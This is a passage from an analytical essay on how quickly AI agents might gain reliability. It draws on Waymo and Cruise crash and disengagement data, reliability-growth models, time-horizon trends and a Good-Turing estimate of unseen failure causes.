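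*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the main result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

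Waymo's lead over human drivers seems to have grown little since then. With a growth slope of 0.4, going from 50 million miles to 220 million should have cut Waymo's injury crash rate by about 45%. That would have taken it from 81% below the human rate to about 90% below, but Waymo reports 82%. This comparison is rough because the two studies use different methods and Waymo had already learned a lot from supervised driving and simulation before these miles began. In its previous update, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, 83% fewer crashes with airbag deployment and 82% fewer with injuries, almost the same as its latest figures.

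One reason may be that better driving can't prevent every crash. About half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which Waymo has reduced by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Even if Waymo eliminated every other kind of injury crash, its injury crash rate would fall by only about half, a gain of 0.3 nines. If many of the front-to-rear collisions are other drivers running into Waymo's cars, they set a minimum for the crash rate, much as grading errors set a minimum for the error rate on an AI test.

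The record neither confirms nor refutes Karpathy's claim, because nobody has published failure rates measured the same way from the early demonstrations to the present, or how much work went into each improvement.

### Time spent on things other than reliability

Other problems took up much of the time since the first good demonstrations. Karpathy says that Waymo's cars are still not economical and that remote staff help them more than passengers might expect, though he admits he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. Regulation also took time. California passed its first law on autonomous cars in 2012 but had no rules for driverless ones until 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

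Since 2020, Waymo has largely focused on expansion. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. According to NetChoice, an industry lobby group, Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities, ten times the level of two years earlier. Dividing the years since 2014 by the number of nines gained would treat the time spent on this expansion as slow progress on reliability.

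No extrapolation of Cruise's disengagement rate could have predicted how its service ended. The rate was clearly falling in 2018 and 2019, but in October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. General Motors later stopped funding the service, and it never reopened.

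### What current AI trends imply

For AI agents, trends in time horizons offer another way to estimate the time per nine. Suppose the 50% time horizon keeps doubling every four months, roughly its recent pace. On a task much shorter than the horizon, the failure rate is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{\kappa}$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and κ is 1 for a constant hazard. For the Weibull curve, κ is the shape parameter, and for the logistic curve it is the slope per doubling divided by ln 2. Each doubling of the horizon therefore divides the failure rate by 2 to the power κ. The time per nine follows from the same formula as for reliability growth, with κ in place of β and the doubling time of the horizon in place of that of testing.

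The last column of the table shows how long an agent starting with a 12-hour horizon would need to reach 99.9% on ten-minute tasks.

| Curve | Months per nine, horizon doubling every 4 months | Months per nine, doubling every 7 months | Months to 99.9% on ten-minute tasks, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 | 23 | 13 |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 per doubling | 15 | 27 | 21 |
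| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 22 | 39 | 38 |
| Logistic, slope 0.41 per doubling | 22 | 39 | 43 |

The estimates in the last column range from about one to three and a half years. With a flatter curve, the agent is further from the target today because it fails more often on short tasks, and it progresses more slowly because each doubling reduces its failure rate by less.

All of these figures depend on the assumptions that the horizon keeps growing at the same pace, that the curve keeps its shape, and that neither grading errors nor careless mistakes on trivial tasks stop the failure rate from falling below some level. The small reliability gains that the Princeton team found over 24 months are another reason for caution, although its tests didn't measure short tasks of a fixed length.

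In this calculation, each nine takes the same amount of time, as Karpathy's claim suggests. But each may take more work than the last, because the industry's inputs are growing quickly. Patel suggested to Karpathy that the current construction boom would multiply the world's AI computing power by ten in a year or two. If the horizon depends on that growth, each nine will take longer when the growth slows.

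### Reasons to expect slower or faster progress

Later nines can be harder to gain when many rare faults cause the remaining failures. Suppose an agent has three nines of reliability, so it fails once in 1,000 tasks. If a single fault causes every failure, the team should find it after about 1,000 tasks, and one repair removes all the failures. If 1,000 different faults each cause one failure in a million tasks, the team has to repair 900 of them to gain a nine, and each takes about a million tasks to appear.

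Self-driving companies have run into many such cases. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped in the road. In 2021, software in a Pony AI test car flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The system shut off, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

Changing conditions can also undo earlier gains. Pan and colleagues treat each change to a model, its instructions or its tools as a repair that may introduce new faults. They estimated a growth slope for cars, but they found no public record that shows both AI agents' failures in real use and how much the agents were used, so nobody can yet estimate one for agents.

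On the other hand, failures can become training data, and one correction can reach every copy of a system. After the power cut, Waymo updated its software to help its cars cope with dark traffic lights. *DRARL* (2025) describes a way to train driving software on reconstructions of its own disengagements, and tests it on four types of disengagement from real road tests. Reliability-growth models already assume that teams learn from failures, so training on failures speeds up improvement beyond that assumption only if it fixes more than the original failure. A model that learns to handle dark traffic lights in general may avoid failures that nobody has seen.

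Patel argued that agents may advance faster than self-driving cars did because language models already have the general understanding that car makers had to build from scratch. Bringing an agent into a new field might be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, since language models still make many mistakes, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical. By running many copies at once, a firm can also do 316 times as much testing without waiting 316 times as long, if it has enough varied tasks and can grade them.

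AI may also speed up the engineering. Claude's reported share of Anthropic's research would allow at most a 1.35-fold speed-up, which would shorten the time needed for each additional nine of reliability from 22 months to about 16. But the recent growth in time horizons already reflects any help AI has given so far, so only further speed-ups would shorten the times in the table.

A firm can learn more about its own remaining work by sorting its agent's failures by cause. The *Good-Turing estimate*, a standard statistical method, estimates the chance that the next failure will have a new cause by using the share of past failures whose cause has appeared only once. Suppose the refund agent has failed 40 times, and 12 of those failures had causes that appear nowhere else in the log. About 30% of future failures would come from causes the firm hasn't seen. Even if the firm fixed every known cause,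 it would gain only about half a nine.
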